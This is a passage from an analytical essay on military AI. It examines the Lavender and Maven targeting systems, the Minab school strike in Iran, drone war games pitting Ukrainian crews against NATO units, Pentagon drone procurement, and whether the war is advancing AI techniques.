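The threshold can greatly affect how much of the list is wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30,000 of Gaza's 2.2 million people are fighters and the program finds 27,000 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else, it adds about 2,200 people, and 7% of the list is wrong. If it wrongly flags 1%, it adds 21,700, and 45% of the list is wrong. An error rate measured one week is therefore a poor guide to a list that officers loosened the next.

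The Israeli army rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian in April 2024. It said that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. But Woodcock says the army describes Lavender as an advanced system for tracking down militants, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a database. The rule about independent examination may well exist, but Abraham's sources were describing what officers did when they had thousands of names to get through.

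Later work has added detail without settling the dispute. In September 2026 *Naza*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, presented further testimony from soldiers about the army's secret methods. Woodcock and Rehak conclude that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law of war. By contrast, Neustein's Israeli opinion piece *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza* (2026) calls such a system an inevitable part of the conflict.

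Gaza's health ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, and Israeli military officials have reportedly accepted a figure of around 70,000. Neither total shows how many people died in strikes that began with Lavender or the Gospel.

Ben Daniel's claim that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI seems too strong. Air forces destroyed cities in the 1940s using paper maps, and according to the same newspaper account, Netanyahu told Halevi he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. The essay is more convincing about how strikes were approved. Officers could approve each one separately as a lawful attack on a named person, and each attack is judged on its own under the law of war. Nobody in that process had to ask whether thousands of such approvals together amounted to something no lawyer would have approved.

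### Maven and the school in Minab

Palantir's Maven Smart System began in 2017 as a Pentagon project for sorting drone footage. It now puts satellite images, radar signals and intercepted communications on one screen, ranks possible targets, finds the unit best placed to attack and suggests a weapon. After a strike, it can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Since late 2024 Maven has also used Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, whereas The New York Times (2026) reported that it doesn't directly create targets but helps identify points of interest.

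The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said AI helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

One of the first day's targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. UN investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Iranian state media gave a total of 182.

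*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises the fullest account of the causes of the strike, which came from officials who described an unreleased Pentagon review to Bloomberg. US databases listed the whole compound as a Revolutionary Guard facility, but by 2017 new walls and separate entrances had apparently cut the school off from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

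An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the military's main target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry, and its replacement is years late. The targeting platform also displayed repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Staff ignored them for "expediency", three sources told CNN, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

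Officials told Bloomberg that some of Maven's users expected the software to flag outdated or contradictory records, although it isn't clear why. The compound was entered into Maven as a military site, and the software recommended it as a target for the first day.

The Pentagon had also cut most of the staff who might have noticed. Its civilian harm teams had shrunk by about 90% in recent years, and the one at Cooper's headquarters had gone from ten people to one. None of these staff reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched. Checking 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take one person working 40 hours a week more than 12 weeks, and would take ten people a little over one week. The base had probably been on the US target list for years, so somebody could have checked it well before the war.

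In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported in March that human analysts had caused the disaster, and that AI might have prevented it by comparing satellite images or searching the internet. Humans still appear to be to blame for the original mistake, an old entry in a database, but Bloomberg later reported that trust in the software helped the mistake survive. People made terrible errors of this kind before there was any AI to trust. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

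Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault and that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". But after the strike, it added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The feature has reportedly caught some already.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). By then the Pentagon had barred Anthropic, which had refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and had recruited OpenAI and others to replace it. According to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), the Pentagon was preparing in September to move all its classified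 AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

The official inquiry's report was still unpublished on 26 November, when *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reviewed the case. The findings reached Cooper's command in April, according to Egypt Independent, which quotes an official attributing the delay to the need to examine failures going back years. In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg story that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the elections on 3 November. President Trump first blamed Iran, and later said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

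In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and said that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". The mission had written to Washington three times without a reply. Human Rights Watch (2026) had called in March for the United States to investigate the strike as a war crime.

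The Minab strike partly supports Bode's argument about norms. In 2024 the Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants, while in 2026 an American admiral praised his AI tools in a video briefing. By September more than 100,000 people were using Maven, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Other suppliers replaced one that had set limits. But Maven is older than the war in Gaza, so the Pentagon didn't need Israel's example. The strike also started the kind of debate that Bode thinks comes too late. Within weeks, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth to ask what AI had done.

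### The military's own interest in reliability

Michael Horowitz and others who think fast fielding can be safe first point to commanders' self-interest. A weapon that often fails wastes money, gives away the crew's position and may kill the commander's own troops. In their view, fast fielding weeds out bad weapons because soldiers stop using them.

Ukraine offers plenty of support for this, from the drone kits that failed quickly in 2024 to the Sky Sentinel gun turrets, whose operators rarely use the autonomous mode even though no treaty or inspector requires that restraint. Self-interest can also encourage restraint at higher levels, since any military would badly want to avoid a mistake like the one Torpey mentions. An American analyst's chatbot falsely reported nuclear weapon components on a Chinese-flagged ship, and US forces then nearly boarded it.

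The Tomahawks at Minab, though, were reliable and destroyed the building chosen as their target. An army's interest in reliable weapons protects civilians from missed shots much more than from being misidentified.

How sure an army needs to be before it strikes depends on which losses it counts. Suppose a strike costs 1 unit and killing a fighter is worth 5. An army that counts nothing else should strike whenever the chance that the target is a fighter exceeds 20%. If it also counts the death of a wrongly chosen person as a loss of 20, it should strike only when that chance exceeds 84%. Both armies want accurate bombs, but only the second has much reason to pay for better identification. Abraham's sources said that Israel used unguided bombs on junior militants because it didn't want to waste expensive ones on them, which suggests how little a mistake could matter to the army.

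### What combat reveals

Defence officials also say that combat exposes faults that tests miss. This is plainly true of drones, because no test range had Russia's jammers and a crew whose drone crashes knows at once that something is wrong.

A strike on the wrong person may look like a success, because the bomb explodes where it was aimed and the army records another dead militant. Minab was unusual because the dead were schoolchildren, so some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit a school. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "about whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", whoever or whatever made the decision. Without that check, he said, a military can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

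Palantir added its new feature after the war exposed a gap, which could count in favour of learning in combat. But an evaluator could have looked for the same gap by entering a dozen converted buildings with out-of-date records into Maven and watching whether anybody noticed. If the Pentagon ran such a trial and the users did well, the war exposed a problem that testing had missed. If it never ran one, a few days of testing in an office could have exposed the problem before 157 people died. The public accounts of the review don't show which happened.

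### Precision and the number of strikes

Better targeting can spare civilians, and an army that gives it up may go back to cruder weapons. Software that checked every target against Google Maps would have given somebody a reason to look again at Minab. Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which have had horrific accidents but far fewer fatal ones than human drivers.

The comparison with cars fails because a faster targeting system lets an army strike far more often, while a safer car doesn't make people drive much farther. If software halves the civilian deaths per strike but the number of strikes triples, total civilian deaths rise by 50%. Ben Daniel says something like this happened before the present war, when bystander deaths grew as Israeli bombs became more accurate.

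More strikes could still save lives if they ended a war sooner. The US military says the quick, repeated strikes that Maven supports keep Iran from rebuilding its forces. By July Cooper had reportedly told the Pentagon that his list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking US forces and tankers in late November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". One war can't prove that faster strikes never shorten a conflict, but so far this one provides little evidence that they do.

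Lewis adds that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, "so they don't get them". The argument from precision therefore depends on what an army orders. An army can use the same techniques to find more targets or to find reasons to remove some, and before Minab the Pentagon seems to have put far more effort into finding targets.

### When a country cannot wait

Delay is also dangerous for a country under invasion. If a new interceptor needs another six months of testing, Russian drones will kill people in that time whom the interceptor might have saved. Ukraine can reasonably accept a less tested weapon than a country at peace would, particularly when most of the risk falls on its own soldiers and citizens.

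The United States had no such excuse in Iran. It chose the date of the attack, and the school had been separate from the base for about nine years. Israel's case is harder to judge, because Hamas had attacked it on 7 October 2023 and was still firing rockets. That could justify haste against a launcher about to fire, but it does little to justify spending only 20 seconds reviewing a strike on a junior militant asleep at home, who would usually still be there the following night.

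### Human approval in Ukraine

Ukraine's principle is to keep a human in the loop on combat decisions, but Tsvok told Hunder that AI systems could eventually outpace humans. Tsvok wants one operating system to recommend decisions at every level, from frontline units to strategic command, and expects a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years if the fighting continues. Ukraine will find it hard to keep to its principle if Russia abandons it.

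Human approval also guarantees less than it seems to. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab. He is probably right, but the strike still destroyed the school. People tend to accept whatever a machine suggests, which researchers call automation bias, and they do so more when they are short of time. Feldstein thinks operators now have so little time to review intelligence that mistakes are certain. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw in Minab a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

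A pilot steering an FPV drone by camera is better placed to avoid a wrongful strike than someone approving a target on a list, because the pilot can see the target and turn away. Terminal guidance reduces that advantage, because once the link fails, nobody can call the drone off if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. How much this matters depends on how often the software loses its target and locks on to something else. An army could measure that on a test range with a few old cars before using the drone near a village.

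## What happens when other armies apply the lessons

In spring 2026 the US Army tested one of its brigades against Ukrainian drone crews at a training range in Hohenfels, Germany. The exercise, Combined Resolve 26-07, is the closest thing so far to an experiment on whether Ukraine's lessons hold for a Western army. About 3,500 American soldiers took part, mostly from the 3rd Armored Brigade Combat Team of the 1st Cavalry Division, which fights with Abrams tanks and Bradley infantry carriers. Crews from Ukraine's 412th Nemesis Regiment reinforced the range's opposing force. According to Meduza (2026), the exercise ran from 9 April to 10 May, and the number of Ukrainians remains undisclosed.

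### What happened at Hohenfels

Heavy vehicles raise dust, and Ukrainian reconnaissance drones found the moving ones within minutes. Other drones then simulated dropping explosives on them or flying into them. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's drones crushed a US armored brigade in a war game*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, US officials said the Ukrainians had "eliminated" the brigade. The losses came so quickly that the organisers had to bring vehicles back as fresh units to keep the exercise going.

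James Andreasen, who coordinated the Ukrainians' participation from Kyiv, adds that they managed this despite "artificial limitations" on what they could do. In *"We Fight Differently" Is Not a Plan* (2026), he credits their way of working more than their drones. They kept constant watch, gave each crew a specialised job, let units talk to each other directly and used Delta to share one picture of the battle.

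The brigade's commander and six of his officers later wrote a review of the exercise. In *Combined Resolve 26-07*, a Greek summary of the review, Dimitratos (2026) says that the two sides had more than 750 engagements in ten days and that the brigade lost 70% of its people and equipment in the first 72 hours. In a Chinese summary, published in the Chinese military's newspaper, Wang (2026) of China's Academy of Military Sciences instead gives about 70% as the share of the brigade's losses that drones caused at first, and says that this share fell below 30% after the Americans changed how they operated. Life.ru's *InfoBRICS* (2026), a Russian report that names the US Army journal Military Review as its source, also gives 70% as a share of losses, but includes losses from artillery fire that drones had directed.

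These are quite different claims. A brigade that lost ten vehicles, seven of them to drones, would fit the Chinese version but not the Greek one. "Eliminated" suggests heavy losses in either case, though a brigade that keeps getting its vehicles back can lose the same tank several times.

If the Chinese version is right, the fall from 70% to 30% may still not mean that the brigade adapted well, because the drones' share of losses can fall without drones destroying fewer vehicles. Suppose the brigade lost 100 vehicles in the first phase, 70 of them to drones. If other weapons went on destroying 30, a drone share of 30% would mean that drones now destroyed only about 13. But the share would also be 30% if drones still destroyed 70 and other weapons destroyed 163. The second case is far-fetched, but something in between is plausible because the brigade switched from defence to attack partway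 through, which could have exposed it to more fire from tanks and guns.

The Ukrainians also changed sides during the exercise. Captain Allan Watson, who commanded a company of Bradleys, writes in Task & Purpose's *My unit took on Ukraine's 'Nemesis' drone hunters. Here's what really happened* that his ten-day training event began on 22 April. His formation went on the attack on the sixth day, and Nemesis worked alongside the Americans for the second half. If the review covers the same ten days, Nemesis was hunting the brigade for only about two of the seven days after the first 72 hours. Some of the improvement, perhaps most of it, could have come from the best drone crews on the range no longer attacking the brigade.

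The Americans did adapt, though. Within hours, Watson's company started changing how it took up positions. It spread out, hid its Bradleys among trees and left the roads for steep gullies, at times crossing 40-degree slopes. The brigade set up jammers to protect areas up to 2 kilometres in radius. It also limited its use of radio, disconnected from the Starshield satellite network and switched off Blue Force Tracker, the system that shows commanders where their own units are.

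Some of these measures have drawbacks. A brigade that switches off its radios and its map of friendly units is harder to find but also harder to command, which matters more in larger attacks. A company can manage for a while with a plan everybody knows, but it's harder to get several battalions to the same place at the same time that way.

### How much the exercise shows

Andreasen expected the brigade to lose and hoped its defeat would push the Army to field drones faster. Senior leaders often told him that American forces would "fight differently" from Ukraine's. He regards Combined Resolve as an answer to this claim, and in particular to Salinas and LeVay's argument that drones dominate in Ukraine because the armies there manoeuvre badly.

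Watson draws a gentler conclusion. He accepts that the sky is now permanently part of the battlefield, and says the Ukrainians gave a "masterclass" in striking targets quickly after spotting them. But he thinks his armour kept his soldiers mobile and protected. In his account, the enemy still needed troops on the ground to exploit what the drones found, and the skies cleared of drones when his company went after their crews.

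Both men have a stake in this, since Andreasen helped to set up the test and Watson commanded some of the troops who reportedly failed it. They also seem to describe different battles. Andreasen writes that an American armoured formation "attempted to attack" and that drones entirely disrupted its manoeuvre. Watson says that his company's first mission was to prepare a defence, and that it spent several days digging positions and moving out to find opposing forces. Other parts of the brigade may have been attacking. But if most of it was defending while Nemesis was on the other side, the exercise is weaker evidence about manoeuvre than Andreasen thinks.

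The scoring rules probably favoured the drones. According to *Ukrainian drones conditionally "destroyed" a US brigade during exercises in Germany*, observers counted a hit whenever a drone hovered over a vehicle or came near it. In Ukraine, many drones fail in the last few hundred metres, close to the target's own jammer, and a tank may survive a hit. The range helped the drones too, because Watson's company had to enter it in a column through the only gate, with Ukrainian drones already overhead. At 14 by 27 kilometres, the range was also too small for the air campaign against depots and workshops that US forces would probably fly in a real war.

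Other conditions favoured the Americans. The Ukrainians had limits on what they could do. Nobody was afraid of dying, whereas in Ukraine a tank crew that has just watched another tank burn may refuse to move.

Similar exercises elsewhere make a fluke unlikely. Babel reported that in a May 2025 exercise in Estonia, Ukrainian and Estonian crews destroyed two NATO battalions in a day with about half the drone density of the real front. A Nemesis platoon commander told the Ukrainian outlet Hromadske that some infantry scattered when a drone approached, while others didn't because they hadn't understood it was a threat (ArmyInform, 2026). The attackers had parked their armour under bushes "as if on a parking lot", according to Euromaidan Press' *Four Ukrainian combat veterans sent to NATO drills*.

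At the Swedish-led exercise Aurora 26 in May 2026, 17 Ukrainians did so much damage that the Swedes had to restart part of the scenario three times, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian drone operators completely wrecked NATO drill scenario, Politico reports* (2026). One tank crew tried to use its main gun against a small commercial drone, a member of the Ukrainian team recalled in the Kyiv Independent's *Meet Ukrainian drone team that demolished NATO forces in war game*.

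All of these exercises matched some of the world's most experienced drone crews against troops who had never faced anything like them. Nemesis, which took part in both Estonia and Germany, belongs to Ukraine's elite drone branch. The results therefore show that Western troops are unprepared for very good drone crews, but not how they would do against average ones or after a few months of practice.

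In its defence, the Army says it sent an old-fashioned brigade. An Army official said its newer mobile brigades had fared much better in similar exercises, according to Leona Salinas in *American Tanks and Soldiers Overwhelmed by Ukrainian Drones in War Games*. Watson also points out that his brigade wasn't in the Army's programme for trying new equipment. LB.ua's *412th Nemesis Regiment soldiers defeat US troops during training exercise in Germany* (2026) describes the brigade's electronic warfare and counter-drone systems as standard.

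Some evidence suggests that equipment and organisation help. In October 2025 an American armoured brigade with its own drone strike troop beat the opposing force at a training centre in California, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. The troop's job was to open a gap for tanks. The brigade doesn't seem to have faced Nemesis, however. At Hohenfels, Meduza reports, Nemesis was just as effective once it was helping the Americans attack. So drones may help a moving army as much as a static one, provided it has them.

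An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, falls between the two camps. It calls massed armour suicidal in Ukraine today, but argues that armies still need armour to take and hold ground and that better air defence may one day let it move again.

To find out whether the brigade has learned to survive, the Army could send it back with better equipment and leave Nemesis on the opposing side for all ten days. The observers should record every drone that a jammer or a cage would have stopped, and publish the number of vehicles lost to each weapon each day.

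### From orders to equipped units

Well before Combined Resolve, the Pentagon had decided it needed more drones. In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo called *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*. In it he told the services to treat small drones more like ammunition than aircraft, allowed colonels to buy them directly, and set a goal of putting cheap drones in every squad by 30 September 2026, the end of the fiscal year.

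An order like this can take a long time to reach a tank company. Corregidor (2026) notes in *Combined Resolve 26-07* that the 3rd Armored Brigade was finishing a nine-month rotation in Poland, Lithuania and Estonia, so it must have deployed soon after Hegseth signed the memo. Few American units were closer to the Russian army. Yet in April Watson's company still lacked the counter-drone equipment he wanted.

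The Drone Dominance Program is the Pentagon's main effort to buy small attack drones in bulk. It held its first competition, the Gauntlet, in February 2026. Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026) reports that the winner, with a score of 99.3, was Skycutter, a small British company with frontline experience in Ukraine and some manufacturing in Atlanta. The competition is a more direct route from the Ukrainian front to an American buyer than the "Test in Ukraine" scheme, in which a good result doesn't lead to a US contract. But the result depends on what the organisers chose to measure, and a company that can build a few excellent drones for a contest must still be able to produce thousands.

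Colonel Ryan Bell, who commands a mobile brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, told the U.S. Army that a brigade in sustained combat would use 1,000 to 1,500 drones a week. He considers one drone in a platoon a niche capability, but believes a company that gets 20 attack drones a day has a new form of combat power. By his estimate, ten brigades fighting for six months would use between 260,000 and 390,000 drones. At an assumed $5,000 each, those would cost $1.3 billion to $2 billion.

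The administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes about $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's organisation for autonomous weapons. Even the upper estimate for ten brigades is less than 4% of that $55 billion, so most of the money would presumably go on larger systems, software and other projects.

After a budget request, Congress has to approve the money, the Pentagon has to sign contracts, and manufacturers have to deliver. Units then need trained crews and spare parts before they are equipped. The best available figure for actual spending is much smaller than the request. In March 2026, Horowitz and Kahn estimated spending on fielding cheap, accurate weapons in large numbers at less than 0.5% of the defence budget, which is under $5 billion if the budget is about $1 trillion. Horowitz, writing for CFR in September, says the $55 billion request should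 have enormous consequences for the Army, but he gives no figures for drones delivered or units equipped.

The memo's squad target is also a weak measure of progress, because a squad with one drone and no trained pilot would meet it. It would be more useful to count the companies that have trained crews and enough drones for a week of fighting. Ukraine can track some of this through DOT-Chain, which records what units order and when it arrives.

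In July 2026 the Pentagon announced a new office to manage nearly all its drone programmes. Its director will answer to the deputy secretary of defense and oversee the development, purchase and upkeep of small and medium drones, uncrewed boats, ground robots and counter-drone systems, along with the AI and swarm software that guide them. Scanlon notes in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026) that the largest programmes stay outside the office. The Air Force, for example, keeps the uncrewed jets it is developing to accompany fighters, and the Navy keeps its large patrol and refuelling drones.

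This is in tension with the memo of a year earlier, which gave colonels purchasing authority. The two could work together if the office ran a catalogue like DOT-Chain's and let units choose from it. If the office also decides what every unit gets, colonels will have lost most of the authority the memo gave them. But the Pentagon does need someone to make its systems work together. Small Wars Journal reports that Operation Clear Horizon, a recent counter-drone trial that drew on Ukrainian combat data, found that US forces had capable tools but hadn't connected them. Results from dozens of earlier exercises were in separate collections that nobody could easily compare.

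Meanwhile the Army decided to end one of its own experiments. In 2025 it had assigned an airborne infantry battalion in Europe to learn from Ukraine and speed up the use of drones for finding and striking targets. Less than a year later it told the battalion to return to its airborne infantry role. Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll, the most prominent remaining champion of drones in the service's leadership, resigned in August.

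Horowitz worries about this but doesn't think it proves the Army has changed its mind. General Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, has been undoing much of what his predecessor did, and the administration is moving forces away from Europe anyway. Keeping an experimental unit forever would also be odd. Ending the experiment is a success if the battalion's pilots become instructors elsewhere and its methods go into every brigade's training, but a waste of a year's work if the pilots return to parachuting and the drones go into storage.

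Some teaching has continued. By September Ukrainians were embedded with US forces for another exercise in Germany, and the Army was adopting tactics it had learned from them, according to ABC News' *Ukrainians embed with US forces during drills* (2026).

### The war with Iran

The war with Iran tested a different part of Ukraine's experience, because long-range weapons mattered much more there than small FPV drones. Both sides used one-way attack drones, which fly into their targets. Iran used Shaheds, and the United States used its own cheap drone, LUCAS, which is modelled on the Shahed. According to Wang, the United States announced in August that it would set up an attack-drone task force.

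Iranian drones and missiles damaged aircraft, radars, satellite communications and command buildings at bases in six Gulf states, according to *Drone Disruption* (2026), an editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Iran had worked out where American aircraft would be parked and tried to destroy them on the ground. US and allied forces still intercepted the great majority of the drones and missiles, and Iran never stopped them from controlling the air.

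American and allied forces therefore faced Ukraine's old problem of shooting down cheap drones without running out of expensive missiles. Euromaidan Press reports that the United States used counter-drone tools proven in Ukraine to protect its troops. Firing one $4 million Patriot missile at each of the 689 drones the United Arab Emirates had counted by 2 March would cost about $2.8 billion. If cheap interceptors stopped 80% of the drones first, firing Patriots at the remaining 138 would cost about $550 million. That would leave more than 500 Patriots to use against ballistic missiles, which cheap interceptors can't catch.

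It is less certain that a Gulf base could reach 80%. A Russian drone heading for western Ukraine crosses hundreds of kilometres of Ukrainian territory, where one crew after another can try to intercept it. A drone crossing the Gulf spends much of its flight over water, so a base on the far shore may get only one good chance. The Gulf states could use the same method, but they would need boats, aircraft or forward positions to get as many attempts at each drone as Ukraine does.

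The drones also served different purposes in the two wars. The editorial treats Ukraine's long-range drones as a substitute for a larger air force. Iran used drones and missiles to frighten its neighbours and wear down American patience. The United States already had the strongest air force in the world, and it's hard to tell what its cheap drones contributed to a campaign of more than 13,000 strikes. American success with them would be weak evidence of how well they would work without jets overhead.

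Air & Space Forces Magazine concludes that drones make control of the air more important, because they are "airpower in another form". The magazine belongs to an association that supports the US Air Force, so its conclusion is unsurprising, but Ukraine's need for interceptors also supports it. Horowitz reads the exchanges with Iran as further evidence that cheap, accurate weapons are now central to war. The two views are compatible if, as Zagorodnyuk argues, drones can keep operating below the jets.

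The war also showed that the Air Force had not fully put into practice a lesson it drew years earlier. Nearly five years ago it adopted a doctrine of spreading its aircraft over many bases so that an enemy couldn't destroy them in one place. The editorial says that American aircraft remain concentrated and in the open, and that the Air Force's ability to disperse them is still uneven. The Air Force needed shelters, fuel and crews at the other bases, which more reports from Ukraine would not have provided.

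US forces in South Korea are taking ideas from both wars. Their air defence crews practise moving launchers before an enemy can find them, and they have borrowed methods of deception from Ukraine, according to *American Army forces in South Korea adapting to new drone threats* (Harper, 2026). Lieutenant General Joe Hilbert, who commands the Eighth Army there, said his troops also look at "what a battlefield looks like when you don't know how to maneuver", and see the advantage of large-scale manoeuvre as a result. This is very close to the argument Andreasen objects to. Hilbert's soldiers have one advantage over Watson's, because they train on the ground they would defend and can check each idea against its hills and roads. But Hilbert assumes that North Korea, which has sent troops to fight for Russia, is learning from the same wars.

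### A German brigade in Lithuania

Germany's 45th Armoured Brigade, permanently based in Lithuania, has begun by fitting its vehicles with improvised cages against drones. Its Leopard 2 tanks and Fuchs troop carriers had them at a 2026 exercise 15 kilometres from the Belarusian border. United24 Media reports that vehicle crews designed the cages independently. One soldier, Marcus, built the cage for a Fuchs himself.

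Russia's cages started this way too, but the German crews don't have the feedback the Russians had, because no drones are attacking their vehicles. A cage that looks sensible may leave a gap over the engine or stop the turret from turning quickly. Germany could test several designs cheaply by mounting them on scrapped vehicles and hiring an experienced Ukrainian drone pilot to attack them, then give the best one to every crew.

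A cage also protects one vehicle from some drones, but it doesn't help a brigade find the enemy or jam a radio link. The US brigade at Hohenfels got a much harder lesson, which covered problems ranging from the dust it raised to its satellite links. But that brigade was at the end of its rotation and about to return to Texas, and its replacement will have to relearn much of this unless somebody passes on the lessons. The German brigade is staying in Lithuania, where its crews can keep rebuilding their cages as the drones change.

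## Whether war advances AI or only spreads its use

People often say the war in Ukraine is pushing AI forward. They may mean that wartime engineers invent new AI techniques, that the fighting produces training data nobody else has, or that armies under pressure adopt AI made elsewhere sooner. Each claim needs different evidence, and an army could gain a great deal from other people's AI without inventing any of its own.

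### Where the techniques came from

The software that finds a tank in drone video mostly descends from programs for finding cars and people in ordinary photographs. A popular family of these programs, YOLO ("you only look once"), dates from 2016. It uses a single neural network to process the whole image and mark every object it recognises, which makes it fast enough for live video. Developers usually train YOLO first on COCO, a public collection from Microsoft whose 328,000 images include cars, apples and clocks. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested six versions of YOLO and two of a rival design as possible tools for spotting military targets. All eight programs were publicly available, even though the team included people from arms companies such as Rheinmetall and Kongsberg.

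Drones that navigate by comparing the ground with a stored map use an even older idea. Ukrainska Pravda pointed out in 2024 that cruise missiles already navigate this way. NASA's Mars helicopter, Ingenuity, steered by images of the surface because Mars has no satellite navigation, and drones with a similar system are nicknamed "Martians", according to The Insider's *General AI*. So military research did produce one of the main techniques in use, but long before this war.

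Much of the hardware is civilian too. Russia's Lancet carries Nvidia computing modules, and Kasapoğlu, in *Ukraine’s Drone War*, warns that Ukraine relies heavily on Chinese sensors, motors and battery cells. Britain and Ukraine are exploring low-power AI chips for future drones, which could become an exception if the project goes further.

The language models in command software also come from civilian laboratories. Palantir sells a platform that lets an officer type a question and get several possible courses of action, each with a predicted result. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, note that such models learned largely from the open internet rather than combat data. The models are also getting cheaper, largely for reasons unrelated to the war. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than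 any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs an army $1 million in computing this year would cost about $77,000 next year. An army gets this saving without doing any research, though it may be smaller for staff work than for benchmarks.

The best public candidate for a technique that came out of the war is a method of training a neural network to detect small drones near the front by sound, which Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov (2026) describe in *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios*. They had plenty of recordings from microphones 10 to 40 metres up on communication towers, but their main training set had only 441 nine-second clips of small drones from the ground-level microphones that troops would use. To make up for this, they suppressed steady background noise,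 gave more weight to the relevant parts of each clip, and also trained the network on tower recordings of other aircraft.

On recordings from combat zones, the program's F1 score, which reflects both missed drones and false alarms, rose from 55.4% to 78.6%. If both kinds of error were equally common, it would still miss about 21 of every 100 drone clips, and about 21 of every 100 alarms would be false. This is progress on a problem the war posed, but earlier researchers had already developed the noise suppression and the method of focusing on part of a clip. The new work is mainly the training procedure and the application of these two techniques to this problem.

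Armies keep their best work secret, so they may have inventions that outsiders haven't seen. But more than 200 Ukrainian companies make drones that use AI, and they badly want customers. If one had a technique that was clearly better than those of civilian laboratories, it would probably be advertising it.

### Turning footage into training data

Combat data means the video, sensor records and strike results that armies gather in war and use to train or test AI. Raw video is of little use for this until a person goes through individual frames, draws a box around each vehicle or soldier and labels what it is. The program then guesses the boxes and labels for the same frames, and a training algorithm measures how far the guesses are from the person's answers and slightly adjusts the program's neural network to reduce the error. After many rounds, developers test the program on labelled frames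 that they kept out of training.

Ukraine has far more raw footage than anyone could label. The Japan Times (2024) reported that OCHI, a non-profit system, had collected 2 million hours of it from more than 15,000 drone crews by December 2024. The defence ministry's labelled collection, Avengers Labs, has 5 million frames. That would be about 46 hours of video at 30 frames a second, although the labellers presumably picked frames from many flights. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" said in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026) that preparing the data was among the most expensive parts of the work. In his experience, good data and labels matter far more than a good model.

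Even so, 5 million frames is far more than the 600,000 training images in Objects365, a large civilian collection. And military images do seem to be necessary. Liezenga and colleagues tested their public programs on 3,316 frames of soldiers, cars, tanks and other military vehicles, filmed at sites in France and Norway. They kept the task easy: the programs only had to tell people from vehicles. The best one still scored just under 30% on a measure that reaches 100% only if a program finds everything and raises no false alarms. Extra training on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities improved the results from the air but worsened those from the ground. Every program did poorly on small objects seen from above, which is how most targets appear in reconnaissance drone footage.

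Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. Their study shows that civilian data falls short, but not how much combat data would add, because they didn't train a program on military images for comparison. Bigger programs did better than small ones, so some of the shortfall may disappear once drones can carry chips powerful enough to run them.

Other countries would find it hard to collect the same material. Steckler and Winter-Levy acknowledge that the United States and Israel have plenty of combat data, but say most of it comes from overhead surveillance and operations against weaker enemies. The US Navy's ships produce about 150 terabytes of sensor data a day and keep very little of it. Russia has a comparable view of the war from the other side, but analysts told Euromaidan Press that it lags behind Ukraine in organising what it records, partly because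 it had relied on Western servers.

### Sharing the data without handing it over

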